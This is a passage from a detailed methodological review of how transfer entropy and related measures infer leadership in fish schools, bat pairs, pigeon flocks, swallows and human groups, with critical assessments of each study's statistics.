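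In the first coin game, where the follower copies a fair coin 90% of the time, the local value is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, whenever the follower copies correctly. When it fails to copy, the value is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits, because a prediction based on the leader's coin would have been wrong. A failure lowers the total by nearly three times as much as a success raises it, but failures happen only one time in ten, so the average is still 0.531 bits.

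The average over the whole record cannot be negative, because more information cannot make predictions worse on average when the probabilities are correct. If the source is useless, the average is zero. An average over selected moments can be negative, and the most interesting results for the tetras are averages of this kind.

### One turn, fish by fish

In the turn that Crosato and colleagues describe in most detail, all five fish reversed direction within about two seconds. Local transfer entropy values were small while the school circled steadily, although many were still significant. They grew as the turn began and peaked near its middle.

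For example, while the second fish was turning, transfer entropy to it had a positive peak from the first fish, which had already turned, and a negative peak from each of the other three, which had not. Transfer entropy from the second fish had a negative peak while the first fish was turning, then three positive peaks as the third, fourth and fifth fish turned.

The average over all 455 turns showed the same pattern. The first fish to turn was informative about all the others, and the last was only misinformative. The three in between were misinformative at first and informative later. The average transfer entropy to each fish from the other four rose steadily with turning order, from a negative peak for the first fish to a positive peak for the last.

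The fitted rule is presumably that a fish tends to turn until it faces the same way as its neighbour. If a fish is halfway through its turn and its neighbour has already reversed, the rule correctly predicts that the fish will keep turning. If the neighbour has not reversed, the rule wrongly predicts that the fish will turn back, so the prediction gets worse. A fish is therefore misinformative because it is still swimming in the old direction, not because it is deceiving the others or holding them back.

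This also means the sign of each peak mostly reflects who turned before whom, which the video already shows. Even that order can be uncertain. Jiang, Giuggioli and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying influential neighbors in animal flocking*, filmed the same species in the same kind of tank. In one of their turns, with the fish numbered 1 to 5, the order was 2-3-1-5-4 by when each fish began to turn, 2-1-3-5-4 by when it was halfway round, and 2-5-1-4-3 by when it finished. Fish 2 was always first, but fish 3 was second, third or last depending on the criterion.

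Jiang and colleagues looked for neighbours whose earlier heading a fish matched closely over very short windows, instead of measuring transfer entropy. They concluded that a fish reacts mainly to one or two neighbours at a time. Crosato and colleagues found that the last fish to turn typically has four informative sources. If Jiang and colleagues are right, some of those sources help to predict the turn without affecting it, as in the shared-leader game. Jiang and colleagues also found no link between a neighbour's distance and how likely it was to be influential, which agrees with the result for midges.

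Crosato and colleagues describe the information flow as what an observer gains or loses by watching one fish to predict another. The observer could be an experimenter, a predator or another fish. The flow may not match the causal influence within the school, but they think it usually indicates some cause, either within the pair or common to both fish. The shielded tank makes a common cause less likely but does not rule it out.

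The results also don't show that any particular fish was a leader, because a different fish could be the first to turn each time. According to Jiang and colleagues, the fish that starts a turn is usually at the front, but every fish can be at the front at some point. *Body orientation change of neighbors leads to scale-free correlation in collective motion*, which analyses U-turns in groups of eight and ten tetras, assumes that each turn has a leader.

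### What the average over a record hides

If a typical turn takes two seconds, the 455 turns fill about 2.5% of the ten hours, so an average over the whole record mostly describes fish circling together, with little for any of them to follow. Averaging can also cancel gains and losses in prediction. A fish that turns third makes predictions worse for a second and then better for a second, so its average could be close to that of a fish that was irrelevant throughout.

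One can divide the record into windows and calculate an ordinary transfer entropy for each, as Lord and colleagues did with a related measure for midges. This shows when the total changes, but Crosato and colleagues point out that it cannot reveal misinformation, because each window's value is still an average based on that window's own probabilities.

### Averages over a whole shoal

In *Cohesion, order and information flow in the collective motion of mixed-species shoals*, Ward, Schaerf and colleagues (2018) used transfer entropy to compare whole shoals. The fish were threespine sticklebacks, ninespine sticklebacks and roach from an English river. The researchers filmed 57 shoals in the river, 12 of which contained two species. In the laboratory, they tested six fish at a time in a ring-shaped arena. Three treatments had one species each, and the other two combined three threespines with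 either three ninespines or three roach. They ran six trials of each treatment and analysed five minutes of each trial, with a lag of five video frames (0.1 seconds).

Ward and colleagues expected more information transfer in single-species shoals. Average transfer entropy differed among the five treatments (p = 0.018), but none of the planned comparisons between kinds of shoal was significant. In every trial the average exceeded all 1,000 surrogate values. This is weaker evidence of influence than it sounds, because resampling individual frames also destroys the slow changes in each fish's own movement, as it did with the midges.

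The results within mixed shoals were clearer. Threespines were stronger sources than roach (p = 0.007) and also swam further forward. Ninespines were stronger sources than threespines (p = 0.001), although the two species' positions in the shoal did not differ significantly. Ward and colleagues take this as a sign that transfer entropy can detect something that positions do not show. They may be right, but the species may also differ in how they swim when alone, and Das and Porfiri showed that such differences can bias the comparison. Ward and colleagues also warn that both species might be responding to something outside the shoal.

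Kent, Lukeman and colleagues (2019), in *Speed-mediated properties of schooling*, asked whether information transfer changes with a school's speed. They filmed groups of five rainbowfish, from five related species, for five minutes in a ring-shaped tank. For each species they divided the recorded speeds into thirds and picked out the longest stretches of slow and fast swimming. They did the same for low and high alignment between neighbours. They discarded stretches shorter than a second, which left 120 to 150 in each category. They excluded the middle thirds because the fish never held a medium speed for a full second.

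Transfer entropy averaged over all pairs was higher in fast schools than in slow ones, and higher in aligned schools than in unaligned ones (both p < 0.001). In unaligned schools it was barely above the level expected by chance. Fast schools were also more aligned, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of speed and alignment. The p-values may also be too small, because the statistical model accounted for differences between species but apparently not for several stretches of data coming from the same group.

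Transfer entropy was higher in aligned schools here, whereas in the tetras it peaked when the school was least aligned. The difference may arise because the tetras were making U-turns. A U-turn disrupts alignment briefly and spreads because fish respond to one another, but fish that stay unaligned for a second or more may not be responding much. High correlation between headings also tends to lower transfer entropy, so alignment alone is unlikely to explain the higher values in aligned schools. Kent and colleagues conclude that fast, aligned schools have an adaptive advantage because their members can coordinate better. The experiment did not test for this advantage, since a neighbour's movement can become more predictable without any benefit to the fish.

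Hunger may also affect transfer entropy through swimming speed. *Entropy and Fractal Techniques for Monitoring Fish Behaviour and Welfare* (Eguiraun and Martinez, 2023), a review for fish farmers, describes an experiment with shoals of X-ray tetras containing different numbers of hungry and fed fish. Average transfer entropy was higher when most of the fish were hungry, but those shoals also swam faster.

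These group averages cannot identify a leader, because they combine both directions of every pair. Suppose one of five coin players flips a fair coin and the other four copy it 90% of the time, one step later. Four of the 20 ordered pairs then have a transfer entropy of 0.531 bits and the rest have zero, so the group average is 0.106 bits. If the five players instead sit in a circle and each copies the player on the left in the same way, nobody leads, but five pairs have 0.531 bits and the average rises to 0.133 bits.

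The same problem applies to the rainbowfish. As they sped up, their neighbours were more often in front or behind and less often alongside, which Kent and colleagues describe as a shift towards leader–follower formations. Testing whether the fish in front led those behind would require calculating transfer entropy separately from front to back and from back to front. Ward and colleagues did something similar when they separated pairs by species, but their result still concerns an average threespine and an average roach.

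Researchers must tell fish apart to analyse them individually, but tagging them can change the result. Eguiraun and Martinez describe a study of zebrafish in which coloured tags affected transfer entropy between the fish, and fish with yellow tags were less likely to influence others.

### The case for time-delayed mutual information

*Probing Asymmetric Interactions with Time-Separated Mutual Information* (2024) proposes using time-delayed mutual information, which needs less data than transfer entropy because it requires the joint probabilities of only two quantities instead of at least three. The nearest-neighbour method that many researchers use is also more accurate for two quantities than for three or more.

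The argument starts from a simple model. The leader moves as it likes, and the follower tries to be where the leader was a time T ago:

follower's position at time t = leader's position at time t − T + error

Mutual information between the two positions is then highest at a delay of T. It is lower at shorter or longer delays because the leader has made further movements that the follower's position does not reflect. A researcher can plot one fish as the leader at positive delays and the other at negative delays, and the side with the peak shows which fish leads. In simulations of two fish that circled independently, the curve was flat.

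The researchers then filmed pairs of golden shiners for thirty minutes each in a ring-shaped tank. In some trials they used bright light and shallow water to make the fish nervous, which kept them together more. They analyzed a single trial in which one fish was nearly always following the other. They say they picked the best-looking data because they wanted to test the method, not to draw conclusions about shiners. The fish swapped places about fifteen times, but one was in front for most of the half hour. The curve had a broad peak on that fish's side, at a delay of about 0.53 seconds, and none on the other side.

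The shiner analysis uses time-delayed mutual information better than the test on simulated two-state pairs, which counted any value above chance as a link and so produced a false link in every run. The shiner analysis instead uses the delay at which mutual information peaks. In the coin game with a persistent leader, delayed mutual information is 0.531 bits from leader to follower at one step, 0.320 bits at no delay and 0.198 bits from follower to leader at one step. Counting any value above chance would make the last value a false link, but the peak is correctly in the direction from leader to follower.

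The peak cannot distinguish leadership from a common cause. In the shared-leader game, the curve for the two followers peaks at one step, and the early follower appears to lead the later one. The simulated fish that produced a flat curve had only the tank and their average speed in common, which makes them an easier case to exclude. The researchers accept that a peak is consistent with leading and following but does not prove it, because other delayed interactions might also produce one. They also recommend transfer entropy when there is no clear hypothesis about how information flows.

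The researchers judged the peak by whether it remained after they smoothed the curve, but did not report how often a similar peak would arise by chance between unconnected fish. They also did not calculate transfer entropy for the same pair, so the trial does not show that transfer entropy would have done worse.

The meaning of the half second is also uncertain. They interpret it as the follower's reaction time and note that it is close to human visual reaction times. But in their model it also determines how far behind the follower swims, so it may reflect the gap between the fish as much as their reaction time. The lags for tetras, sticklebacks and rainbowfish were only 0.10 to 0.12 seconds, although those studies measured changes in heading, not position.

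### When the roles change

The second shiner sometimes led, but the curve had no peak for it. In the simulations, the curve had a peak on each side when two fish took turns leading and led equally often. A single curve for a whole recording can therefore miss a fish that leads too briefly or too rarely.

Transfer entropy has the same weakness. Eguiraun and Martinez warn that many studies of fish cover a short period and assume that the leader stays the same. They describe an experiment with groups of two to ten zebrafish in which any fish could start a collective movement, though some did so more often.

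A version of the first coin game in which the two players swap roles during the game shows what a single average means in such a group. The table gives transfer entropy in bits for the whole game.

| Player A leads | A to B | B to A | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the time | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Three quarters of the time | 0.278 | 0.029 | 0.249 |
| Half the time | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0 |

When the players share the lead equally, the net transfer entropy is zero, although one of them was leading at every moment. The values in each direction also shrink. Calculating transfer entropy from A to B separately for each half of the game and averaging the results would give 0.266 bits, more than twice the 0.119 bits for the whole game. The whole-game value is lower because it uses one set of probabilities for two different situations.

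A net value between these extremes is ambiguous because it can reflect either strong leadership for part of the game or weaker leadership throughout. For example, a player who leads three quarters of the time has almost the same net value as one who always leads but whose partner copies only about 78% of the moves.

The obvious remedy is to analyse shorter windows. Mwaffo, Keshavan and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting intermittent switching leadership in coupled dynamical systems*, calculate net transfer entropy in successive windows and keep a running total for each individual. The total rises while the individual leads and falls while it follows, so a peak or a trough marks a change of role. In larger groups, where a leader may keep some influence after losing the lead, they also look for a large change in the total's slope.

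The window has to be long enough to estimate transfer entropy but shorter than the time between changes in leadership. Mwaffo and colleagues choose its length by simulating pairs that change roles at a set time, then lengthening the window until adding more data makes no difference. For simulated fish that swapped roles after 60 seconds, they tried windows of 1 to 10 seconds. This method assumes that the simulated fish behave like the real ones.

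Short windows have the same problems as short records. Mwaffo and colleagues sorted the fish's movements into 18 bins, which gives 5,832 possible combinations, but their longest window contained only 1,000 simulated time steps. A three-minute recording also contains 18 ten-second windows, so a test at the 5% significance level would find a leader in about one of them by chance.

For the tetras, even a one-second window would be too long to follow the turn from fish to fish, and at 50 frames per second it would hold only 50 samples. With local transfer entropy, the analyst can instead estimate the probabilities from the whole record and then average the local values over short stretches. In the coin game, when A and B each lead half the time, the local values from A to B average 0.363 bits while A leads and −0.126 bits while B leads. Comparing the local values in the two directions over ten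 steps picks the wrong leader less than 1% of the time and gives a tie about 2% of the time.

This works only if a follower responds to its leader the same way throughout the record. Suppose A leads for the whole game, and B copies A 90% of the time in the first half and shows the opposite face 90% of the time in the second. Over the whole game, A's face does not help predict B's next one, so every local value from A to B is zero. Analyzing each half separately would give a transfer entropy of 0.531 bits in both.

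## Bats and birds in flight

Cameras often record a flying animal for only about a second, and nobody controls what it reacts to. Three studies, all co-authored by Nicole Abaid of Virginia Tech, have applied transfer entropy to wild bats flying in pairs, and their results differ on which bat leads.

### Three studies of bats in pairs

Orange and Abaid (2015), in *A transfer entropy analysis of leader-follower interactions in flying bats*, reduced each bat's three-dimensional path to a single time series, the inverse of its curvature, which is large when the path is nearly straight. When they allowed time for one bat to respond to the other, they found a trend suggesting a leader–follower interaction between the front and rear bats, presumably with the front bat leading. The trend was not significant, which they attribute partly to the small number of pairs.

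Roy, Howes and colleagues (2019), in *Extracting Interactions between Flying Bat Pairs Using Model-Free Methods*, studied mouse-eared bats leaving a cave in Shandong, China, after sunset. In 2014 they filmed ten pairs flying without obstacles. In 2015 they hung thin films across the flight path to form a maze. Fourteen pairs flew through it and six turned away. Without the maze, transfer entropy between the curvatures of the bats' flight paths was significant only from the rear bat to the front bat. With the maze, it was significant in both directions, whether the bats flew through or turned away.

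Shaffer and Abaid (2020), in *Transfer Entropy Analysis of Interactions between Bats Using Position and Echolocation Data*, recorded 20 pairs of gray bats leaving a culvert in Virginia, ten in the first ten minutes and ten about 45 minutes later. For speed, transfer entropy was significant in both directions among the early pairs. Among the late pairs it was significant only from rear to front, but the values for the two directions were close. For curvature, the only significant result was from rear to front among the early pairs.

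| Study | Pairs | Flight time | Variable | Lag | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange and Abaid | Probably the ten without obstacles below | Probably about 7 s in all | Inverse curvature | One step, and longer delays | Each pair analysed separately |
| Roy and colleagues | 30, of which ten without obstacles | 53 s in all, 7 s without obstacles | Curvature | 0.006 s | Above the 95% interval from 100 re-paired datasets |
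| Shaffer and Abaid | 20 | At least 0.3 s per pair | Curvature and speed | 0.008 s | More than one standard deviation above the mean of 250 re-paired datasets |

According to Roy and colleagues, the 2015 study used the same obstacle-free pairs as they did, so the bats' behaviour is unlikely to explain why the two results differ. The methods did differ, however. The 2015 study sorted values into bins and analysed each pair separately, whereas Roy and colleagues joined the pairs into one record and used a nearest-neighbour estimate. The direction of the earlier trend is also uncertain, because Shaffer and Abaid describe both previous studies as showing more information flow from the rear bat.

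### Seven seconds of flight

The obstacle-free result rests on 1,317 time steps at 180 per second, or about seven seconds of flight shared among ten pairs. The cameras took only 60 frames per second, so about two thirds of those steps are interpolated from a smooth curve. The result was significant only when the estimate used more than five neighbours, and Roy and colleagues used eight. A claim about leadership needs a test of the difference between directions, but they reported only tests of each direction against its own control.

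A lag of 0.006 seconds is also too short for a bat to respond. *Delayed Response and Biosonar Perception Explain Movement Coordination in Trawling Bats* (Giuggioli, McKetterick and Holderied, 2015), which did not use transfer entropy, found that Daubenton's bats copied each other's headings up to half a second later. These bats call only once every 0.07 to 0.1 seconds.

When tracks are smooth, calculating transfer entropy over a very short lag can make a leader and a follower almost indistinguishable. Suppose the front bat's turning varies smoothly and at random, with a bell-shaped autocorrelation that falls to 0.61 after 0.3 seconds. The rear bat repeats every turn exactly 0.3 seconds later, and the front bat ignores it. With steps of 1/180 second and one step of history, transfer entropy is 0.65 bits from front to rear and 0.61 bits from rear to front.

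The two transfer entropies are close because a bat's next value depends mostly on whether its turn is tightening or easing, which its present value does not show. The rear bat repeats the front bat's turns 0.3 seconds later, so its value helps predict how the front bat's turn is changing. The front bat's value is almost as useful for predicting the rear bat's. With seven seconds of data, chance errors could easily reverse such a small difference. Using a lag of 0.3 seconds would clearly distinguish the two bats.

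Curvature also measures only how sharply a bat turns, not which way, so a bat that follows its partner to the left looks the same as one that swerves to the right. When Roy and colleagues used three-dimensional velocity instead, they again found transfer only from rear to front when there were no obstacles, but the result for the pairs that turned away from the maze disappeared in both directions.

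### Conditions that a pair shares

Both bats in a pair have to avoid the same walls and films, and the front bat usually reaches them first. To account for this, Roy and colleagues, like Shaffer and Abaid, compared real pairs with artificial ones that combined front and rear bats from different pairs. All the bats flew through the same space, so re-pairing should preserve much of the effect of its shape. It does not preserve anything that only one pair shared, such as a gust of wind or choosing the same gap in the maze.

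Joining the pairs into one record makes this worse. Suppose each pair is two players who flip coins and ignore each other. In half the pairs, both players' coins land heads 90% of the time, and in the other half, both land heads 10% of the time. Transfer entropy is zero within each pair but 0.091 bits in each direction in the joined record, because one player's flips give a clue to which kind of coin the other has. Re-pairing players at random removes the clue, so transfer entropy would be higher for the real pairs than for the random ones, and the real pairs would appear to influence each other.

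The full dataset of Roy and colleagues combines flights with and without a maze, filmed by different cameras, and their controls for it re-paired bats across all these conditions. The significant transfer they found in both directions is therefore weak evidence that the bats influenced each other. The speed results from Virginia may have a similar explanation. Shaffer and Abaid noticed that paired bats tended to speed up or slow down at a similar rate, even when their average speeds differed by more than 2 metres per second. They suggest that the bats share information about acceleration, but something outside the pair could have affected both.

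Their threshold, one standard deviation above the mean for re-paired bats, was also low. If the values from re-paired bats are normally distributed, about 16% of them exceed it. Shaffer and Abaid made six comparisons of curvature without calls (two directions for the early pairs, the late pairs and all pairs together). If the six were independent, at least one would pass by chance about 65% of the time. They overlap, so the true figure is somewhat lower, but a single significant result in turning is still not surprising.

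### Calls from behind

Roy and colleagues point out that bats find their way by echolocation, emitting calls and listening for the echoes. The rear bat's calls travel forward to the front bat, which could use them to respond to a partner it cannot see.

Shaffer and Abaid tested this idea by recording calls with eight microphones. They assigned each call to one of the bats and added to the analysis a series that was 1 when a bat called and 0 otherwise. Including this series raised the transfer entropy from the rear bat to the front bat for turning in the early pairs. They suggest that the front bat listened to the rear bat's calls and adjusted its turns.

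However, adding the calls lowered most of the other values for turning. Extra information about the source cannot lower the true transfer entropy, so the drops must come from estimation error or from adding the target's calls too, which changes what the analysis is predicting. If they come from estimation error, the rise among the early pairs could also be an error. If they come from adding the target's calls, the rear bat may have helped to predict when the front bat called instead of how it turned.

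Other evidence points the opposite way. Giuggioli and colleagues filmed 70 flights by pairs of bats hunting over a reservoir. In 99% of the observations of one bat copying another, the copying bat was where its own calls would have echoed off its partner. The pattern did not fit eavesdropping on the partner's calls, because the copying bats were mostly on the side where those calls were weakest. A bat's sonar points forward, so it can detect a bat in front much more easily than one behind. But these bats were hunting and belonged to another species, so the result may not apply to bats leaving a roost.

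Even if a front bat changes its path in response to calls from behind, the rear bat may be interfering with its sonar rather than leading it. Shaffer and Abaid describe an experiment in which free-tailed bats navigated worst when artificial calls came from behind them.

### Convergent cross mapping

Roy and colleagues also used convergent cross mapping, a method from the study of dynamical systems. It assumes that a cause leaves traces in its effect, so, unlike transfer entropy, it works backwards, using the effect's history to reconstruct the cause.

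To test whether the rear bat drives the front bat, the analyst takes a short sequence of the front bat's curvatures and finds the most similar sequences elsewhere in its record. The analyst then uses the rear bat's curvatures at those other moments to estimate its curvature at the time of the original sequence. The correlation between the estimates and the true values measures how accurate the estimates are. If the influence is real, the correlation should rise as the record gets longer and then level off.

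For the obstacle-free pairs, the correlation was about 0.75 for influence from rear to front and 0.35 from front to rear. Both exceeded the values from re-paired bats. Roy and colleagues conclude that the rear bat led, which agrees with the transfer entropy result. However, the larger correlation was still rising at the end of the record, so it did not pass the levelling-off test. Both methods also used the same seven seconds of flight, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

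For the pairs that flew through the maze, and for all the pairs together, transfer entropy was significant in both directions, but convergent cross mapping found nothing significant. Roy and colleagues treat these results as consistent because neither method identified one leader. But the methods disagree about whether the bats influenced each other. If they did, each bat's data should contain traces of the other's, and convergent cross mapping should have been significant in both directions.

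### Whether the front bat was ever the leader

Nobody knew which bat was leading, so none of this shows that the result from transfer entropy was wrong. The "front bat" was only the one that entered the cameras' view first. In the robot experiments, by contrast, the experimenters had programmed one partner to ignore the other, so they knew it wasn't following.

The bats may not have stayed in the order in which they entered. In the six pairs that turned away from the maze, the bat that entered second could have ended up ahead. These pairs account for half of all the time steps in Roy and colleagues' data.

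Giuggioli and colleagues had a better reason to call some front bats leaders. They defined a chase as a flight in which one bat passed through positions that another had recently occupied, so the bat ahead determined the path. Chases made up only 4% of their paired data. Another 22% was coordinated flight, in which one bat copied the other's heading but was not always behind it, and the bats sometimes swapped roles. The remaining 74% showed no clear interaction. If bats leaving a roost behave similarly, there may be no leader for most of the flight time in the transfer entropy studies.

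### Pigeon hierarchies from time lags

Research on leadership in birds has relied mostly on homing pigeons carrying satellite loggers, and on lagged correlation. Nagy and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks*, applied this method to the flight directions of every two birds in flocks of up to ten. *Robustness of flight leadership relations in pigeons* (2016) writes the correlation as

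Cᵢⱼ(τ) = average over t of vᵢ(t) · vⱼ(t + τ)

where v is a bird's direction of flight, as an arrow of length one, and τ is the delay. If C is largest at a positive delay, bird i counts as the leader. The average delay in the 2010 study was between 0.3 and 0.4 seconds. The birds formed a hierarchy in which, if A led B and B led C, A also led C.

This orderly ranking does not prove that the birds followed one another, because they would also produce such a ranking if they each responded to the same landmark, some always sooner than others. The ranking may also leave out much of what happens in a flock. *Reciprocal relationships in collective flights of homing pigeons* (2011) found that the most frequent delay between two birds was zero, which identifies no leader.

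The ranks also don't correspond to obvious differences between the birds. AIP Publishing's *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2019), a news release about a later study of pigeon flocks, reports that previous work had shown flight hierarchies to be independent of dominance. In *Lack of experience-based stratification in homing pigeon leadership hierarchies*, Watts, Pettit and colleagues (2016) tested flocks in which half the birds had flown home from the release site before. As the title indicates, the experienced birds did not occupy the upper ranks. Neither finding shows that the ranks are wrong, because a bird that dominates others on the ground does not necessarily lead them in the air.

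A pigeon that repeatedly flies home alone develops its own habitual route. When two birds with different routes fly together, an observer can identify the leader by whose route the pair takes, without using delay or position. Freeman, Mann and colleagues (2010) used this standard in *Group decisions and individual differences* and found that birds that had kept more faithfully to their own route when alone were more likely to lead. This comes closer to a known leader than anything in the bat studies, although it identifies which bird determined the route, not which bird started each turn.

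### Naive and experienced pigeons

The group that studied tandem runs in ants and termites also applied transfer entropy to pigeons. *Naïve individuals promote collective exploration in homing pigeons* (Valentini et al., 2021) re-analyses an experiment in which birds passed routes on through a chain of partners. The first bird flew home alone 12 times, then 12 times with a naive partner, one that did not know the route. Another naive bird then replaced the more experienced member of the pair. Each of the ten chains continued for five generations.

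These pairs eventually flew more direct routes than single birds or pairs that stayed together. Their efficiency (the straight-line distance home divided by the distance flown) reached 0.92, compared with 0.83 for single birds and 0.85 for fixed pairs. Valentini and colleagues asked whether the experienced bird led while the naive one learned, or both contributed.

Valentini and colleagues recorded every 0.2 seconds whether each bird was turning clockwise or counterclockwise. For each of 343 flights, they calculated transfer entropy from one bird's present turn to the other's next turn, given the other's last ten turns. Transfer entropy was significantly higher than for birds that had not flown together, and they conclude that the birds influenced each other. The naive bird was more informative in the first two generations of pairs, the two were about equal in the fourth generation of the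 chain, and the experienced bird was more informative in the fifth.

Valentini and colleagues also report that each bird's behaviour explained about 20% of the other's future turns. This figure is probably much too high. An average flight lasted 8.65 minutes, or about 2,600 time steps, but there are 1,024 possible histories of ten turns in two directions. Two unrelated series of fair coin flips of the same length would give an average transfer entropy estimate of about 0.21 bits.

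Valentini and colleagues chose the settings that gave the largest total transfer, which may have added to the problem. For the unrelated coins, the estimate also peaks at a history of ten steps, and is lower with nine or eleven. Pigeons' turns do not behave like coin flips, so the size of the error in the real flights is uncertain. The comparison with re-paired birds accounts for this error, since their estimates are too high as well. The evidence that the birds influenced each other is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the size of that influence.

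### Who began exploring

Valentini and colleagues used local transfer entropy to find out which bird led at each moment. Within about 30 metres, the bird ahead was consistently more informative than the one behind. They then used position as the measure of leadership, so their results about exploration depend on transfer entropy only indirectly.

A pair counted as exploring when it was at least 300 metres from its previous route. On a new pair's first flight together, the naive bird was ahead in 70.5% of the 44 transitions from the known route to exploration (p < 0.01). On later flights, the two birds were about equally likely to begin exploring. They also took turns in front, for periods whose lengths looked partly random. Each bird was ahead for about half the flight, except in the third generation, when the naive bird was ahead for 54% of it.

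Valentini and colleagues conclude that experience did not determine leadership after the first flight. Earlier studies that judged leadership by route found that the more experienced bird usually led when the difference in experience was large. These findings are compatible, because one bird can determine where a pair ends up while its partner makes half the small turns along the way.

A bird's position is also an uncertain sign of leadership in these flights. The loggers' error in relative position was typically 1.69 metres, so two birds flying nearly side by side could seem to change places when neither had moved ahead. Pigeons also steer by landmarks, so the bird in front may only be the first to reach a road or wood where both would turn anyway. Re-pairing does not remove this effect, as with the ants in the bent corridor.

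### Swallows that exchange roles

Mwaffo and colleagues tested their method, which keeps a running total of net transfer entropy over successive windows, on simulated animals and on cliff swallows. The swallow data came from an earlier study of a colony of about 50 birds at a highway bridge in North Carolina, where swallows compete over nests. Cameras filming at 100 frames per second had recorded 39 paired flights, each lasting 0.7 to 4.7 seconds. In each flight, one bird was always ahead on the shared path, and the earlier researchers had called that bird the leader.

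Mwaffo and colleagues analysed acceleration because the birds varied their speed as well as their direction. Over whole flights, average transfer entropy was larger from the front bird to the rear bird than in reverse (t = 5.23, p < 0.01). This is plausible for a chase, since the bird behind has to react to the one ahead. Individually, 22 flights showed the front bird as the leader, two showed the rear bird as the leader, and 15 were inconclusive.

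With windows of 0.25 seconds, the method detected a change of leader in 16 of the 39 flights. Mwaffo and colleagues suggest that the rear bird sometimes herded the front bird instead of chasing it. They checked the videos and found that flights with a change of leader tended to have sharp turns and large accelerations.

In simulated pairs of flocking particles that exchanged roles after 10,000 steps, the method detected every change and placed it at step 10,200 on average. But each window in those simulations contained 1,000 steps, and a swallow window has only 25 frames. With the ten bins that Mwaffo and colleagues used, those 25 frames are spread across 1,000 possible combinations.

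The researchers chose the window length by joining a flight with a constant leader to a copy of itself with the birds' labels swapped. This showed that the method could detect a real change of leader, but not how often it would report a change that hadn't happened.

Chance alone could often make two swallows appear to exchange the lead. A two-second flight contains eight windows. If a coin flip decided which bird appeared to lead in each window, about half of such flights would contain two windows in a row led by one bird, followed directly by two led by the other. Mwaffo and colleagues required at least this pattern before counting a change. Their smoothing and their threshold for weak links alter the exact figure. They did not report how many changes their method finds when it pairs birds from different flights. Without that comparison, the 16 changes are weak evidence that the swallows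 exchanged roles.

### The front or the centre of a flock

Little of the evidence on leadership in birds comes from transfer entropy. The pigeon and swallow studies that used it both examined pairs, while studies of larger flocks inferred hierarchies from lagged correlation. *Bounded entropy production constrains hierarchical decision-making in homing pigeon flocks* (2026) still uses lagged correlation, ranking birds in flocks of two, four and eight by the delay at which their directions match best.

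An exception is *Probabilistic causal inference for coordinated movement of pigeon flocks* (2020), which applied causation entropy to three flocks and accounted for other neighbours. The most influential birds were those closest to the flock's centre and average direction. The study that AIP Publishing describes, by a group from the same university, reported the same pattern in three flocks of ten and found that which birds were influential was likely to change during a flight. The lag-based studies had instead found that birds nearer the front tended to have more influence.

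Birds in the centre might have more influence because more neighbours can see them. But they could also seem influential without affecting anyone. If every bird heads in a common direction with small deviations of its own, the bird closest to the average direction is the best single guide to where the others will head next. Conditioning on a few neighbours would not fully remove this advantage, because each neighbour is a noisier guide to the common direction.

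## People moving and working together

In studies of people, experimenters can tell participants who should lead and ask them afterwards who they thought was leading, which isn't possible with bats or pigeons. In some studies the researchers assigned a leader, in others they inferred one from the data, and in the rest they waited to see whether one emerged.

### String quartets with a secret leader

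In *Body sway reflects leadership in joint music performance* (2017), Chang, Livingstone and colleagues assigned one member of a string quartet to lead without telling the other three who it was. Two quartets took part, and each played 12 pieces they had not rehearsed, according to Medical Xpress' *String quartets become guinea pigs for a social interaction study* (2017). The researchers recorded the musicians' sway with motion capture and used Granger causality, a linear method related to transfer entropy, to measure how well each player's sway predicted the others'.

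Leaders influenced the other players more than followers did, and were influenced less. This held even when the musicians couldn't see each other, though the effect was larger when they could. Without sight, the players could not have been following each other's sway. Klein, Wood and colleagues (2022), in *Follow the sound of my violin*, suggest that sway reflects how a musician plans the coming notes, which the others can hear.

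The experiment's most convincing feature is that the researchers assigned different players to lead. A cellist may sway differently from a violinist, and Das and Porfiri showed that such differences can bias a comparison. But fixed differences between players or instruments cannot explain why the players' relative influence changed when the leader did.

It is less clear how the leaders gained this influence. Klein and colleagues cite another study in which assigned leaders exaggerated their bow movements. If leaders also sway more, that alone could raise their measured influence, just as larger random disturbances raised the measured influence of one simulated animal. The quartet result is an average over many performances, so we can't tell from it how often the method would identify the leader of a single piece.

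Klein and colleagues made it more certain who led by using a recording as the leader. Ten professional violinists played along at home with recordings of two folk tunes, eight times each. The recordings could not respond to the violinists, so this was an open-loop experiment, like those with preset fish replicas. The researchers compared changes in the loudness of the recording and the violinist. Granger causality was higher from recording to violinist than in reverse, which correctly identified the recording as the leader.

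### Search teams with an elected leader

In some wilderness searches, a team sweeps an area by walking in parallel lines. In *Speed, slope, and synchrony*, Hashimoto, Aung and colleagues (2026) analysed satellite tracks from searches in Virginia, including 18 tracks from six such teams. The researchers used the tracks to choose a leader for each team, whom they call "elected" although the searchers did not vote.

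The leader of a team was taken to be the member with the most votes from pairwise comparisons. Each comparison found the time lag at which the distances the two members had walked so far matched best. If one member was ahead by more than a second, that member got the vote. If the lag was a second or less, the vote went to whoever had walked further for at least 51% of the time.

Hashimoto and colleagues then calculated transfer entropy from the leader's walking speed to each follower's, using one value per second and a lag taken from the correlation between the two. For comparison, they cut the leader's record into 60-second blocks, shuffled the blocks 1,000 times and used a z-test to see whether the real value exceeded the shuffled ones. Transfer entropy was positive in four of the six teams and negligible in the other two. The median lag between searchers' changes in speed was 2 seconds,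 and about 90% of lags were under 10 seconds.

This is weak evidence that transfer entropy can find a team's leader. Hashimoto and colleagues chose each leader because that person's progress came earlier than the others', so that person's speed would be expected to help predict theirs. They call the analysis a validation, but it used the same tracks they had used to choose the leaders. They also calculated transfer entropy only from leader to follower, so it is unknown which direction had the larger value.

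The tracks came from different GPS devices, and Hashimoto and colleagues filled in positions along a straight line between recorded ones to get one position per second. This spreads any change of speed over the whole gap between two recorded positions, including the time before the change happened. A searcher whose device recorded less often could therefore seem to change speed before the others.

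### Tapping in turn

Leaders can also emerge without anybody assigning them. In *Transfer entropy for synchronized behavior estimation of interpersonal relationships in human communication* (Takamizawa and Kawasaki, 2019), 24 men tapped keys alternately in pairs for five minutes at a time. Each man heard both his own taps and his partner's, and had to match the interval his partner set.

They first tested transfer entropy on pairs of computer programs. Each program chose its next interval partly at random, around an average of one second, and partly by copying its partner's last interval. The program with more random timing counted as the leader, because it adapted less. Like Schreiber, they had to choose a radius for counting similar moments. The table shows how often transfer entropy correctly identified the leader and follower in 100 runs of each pair.

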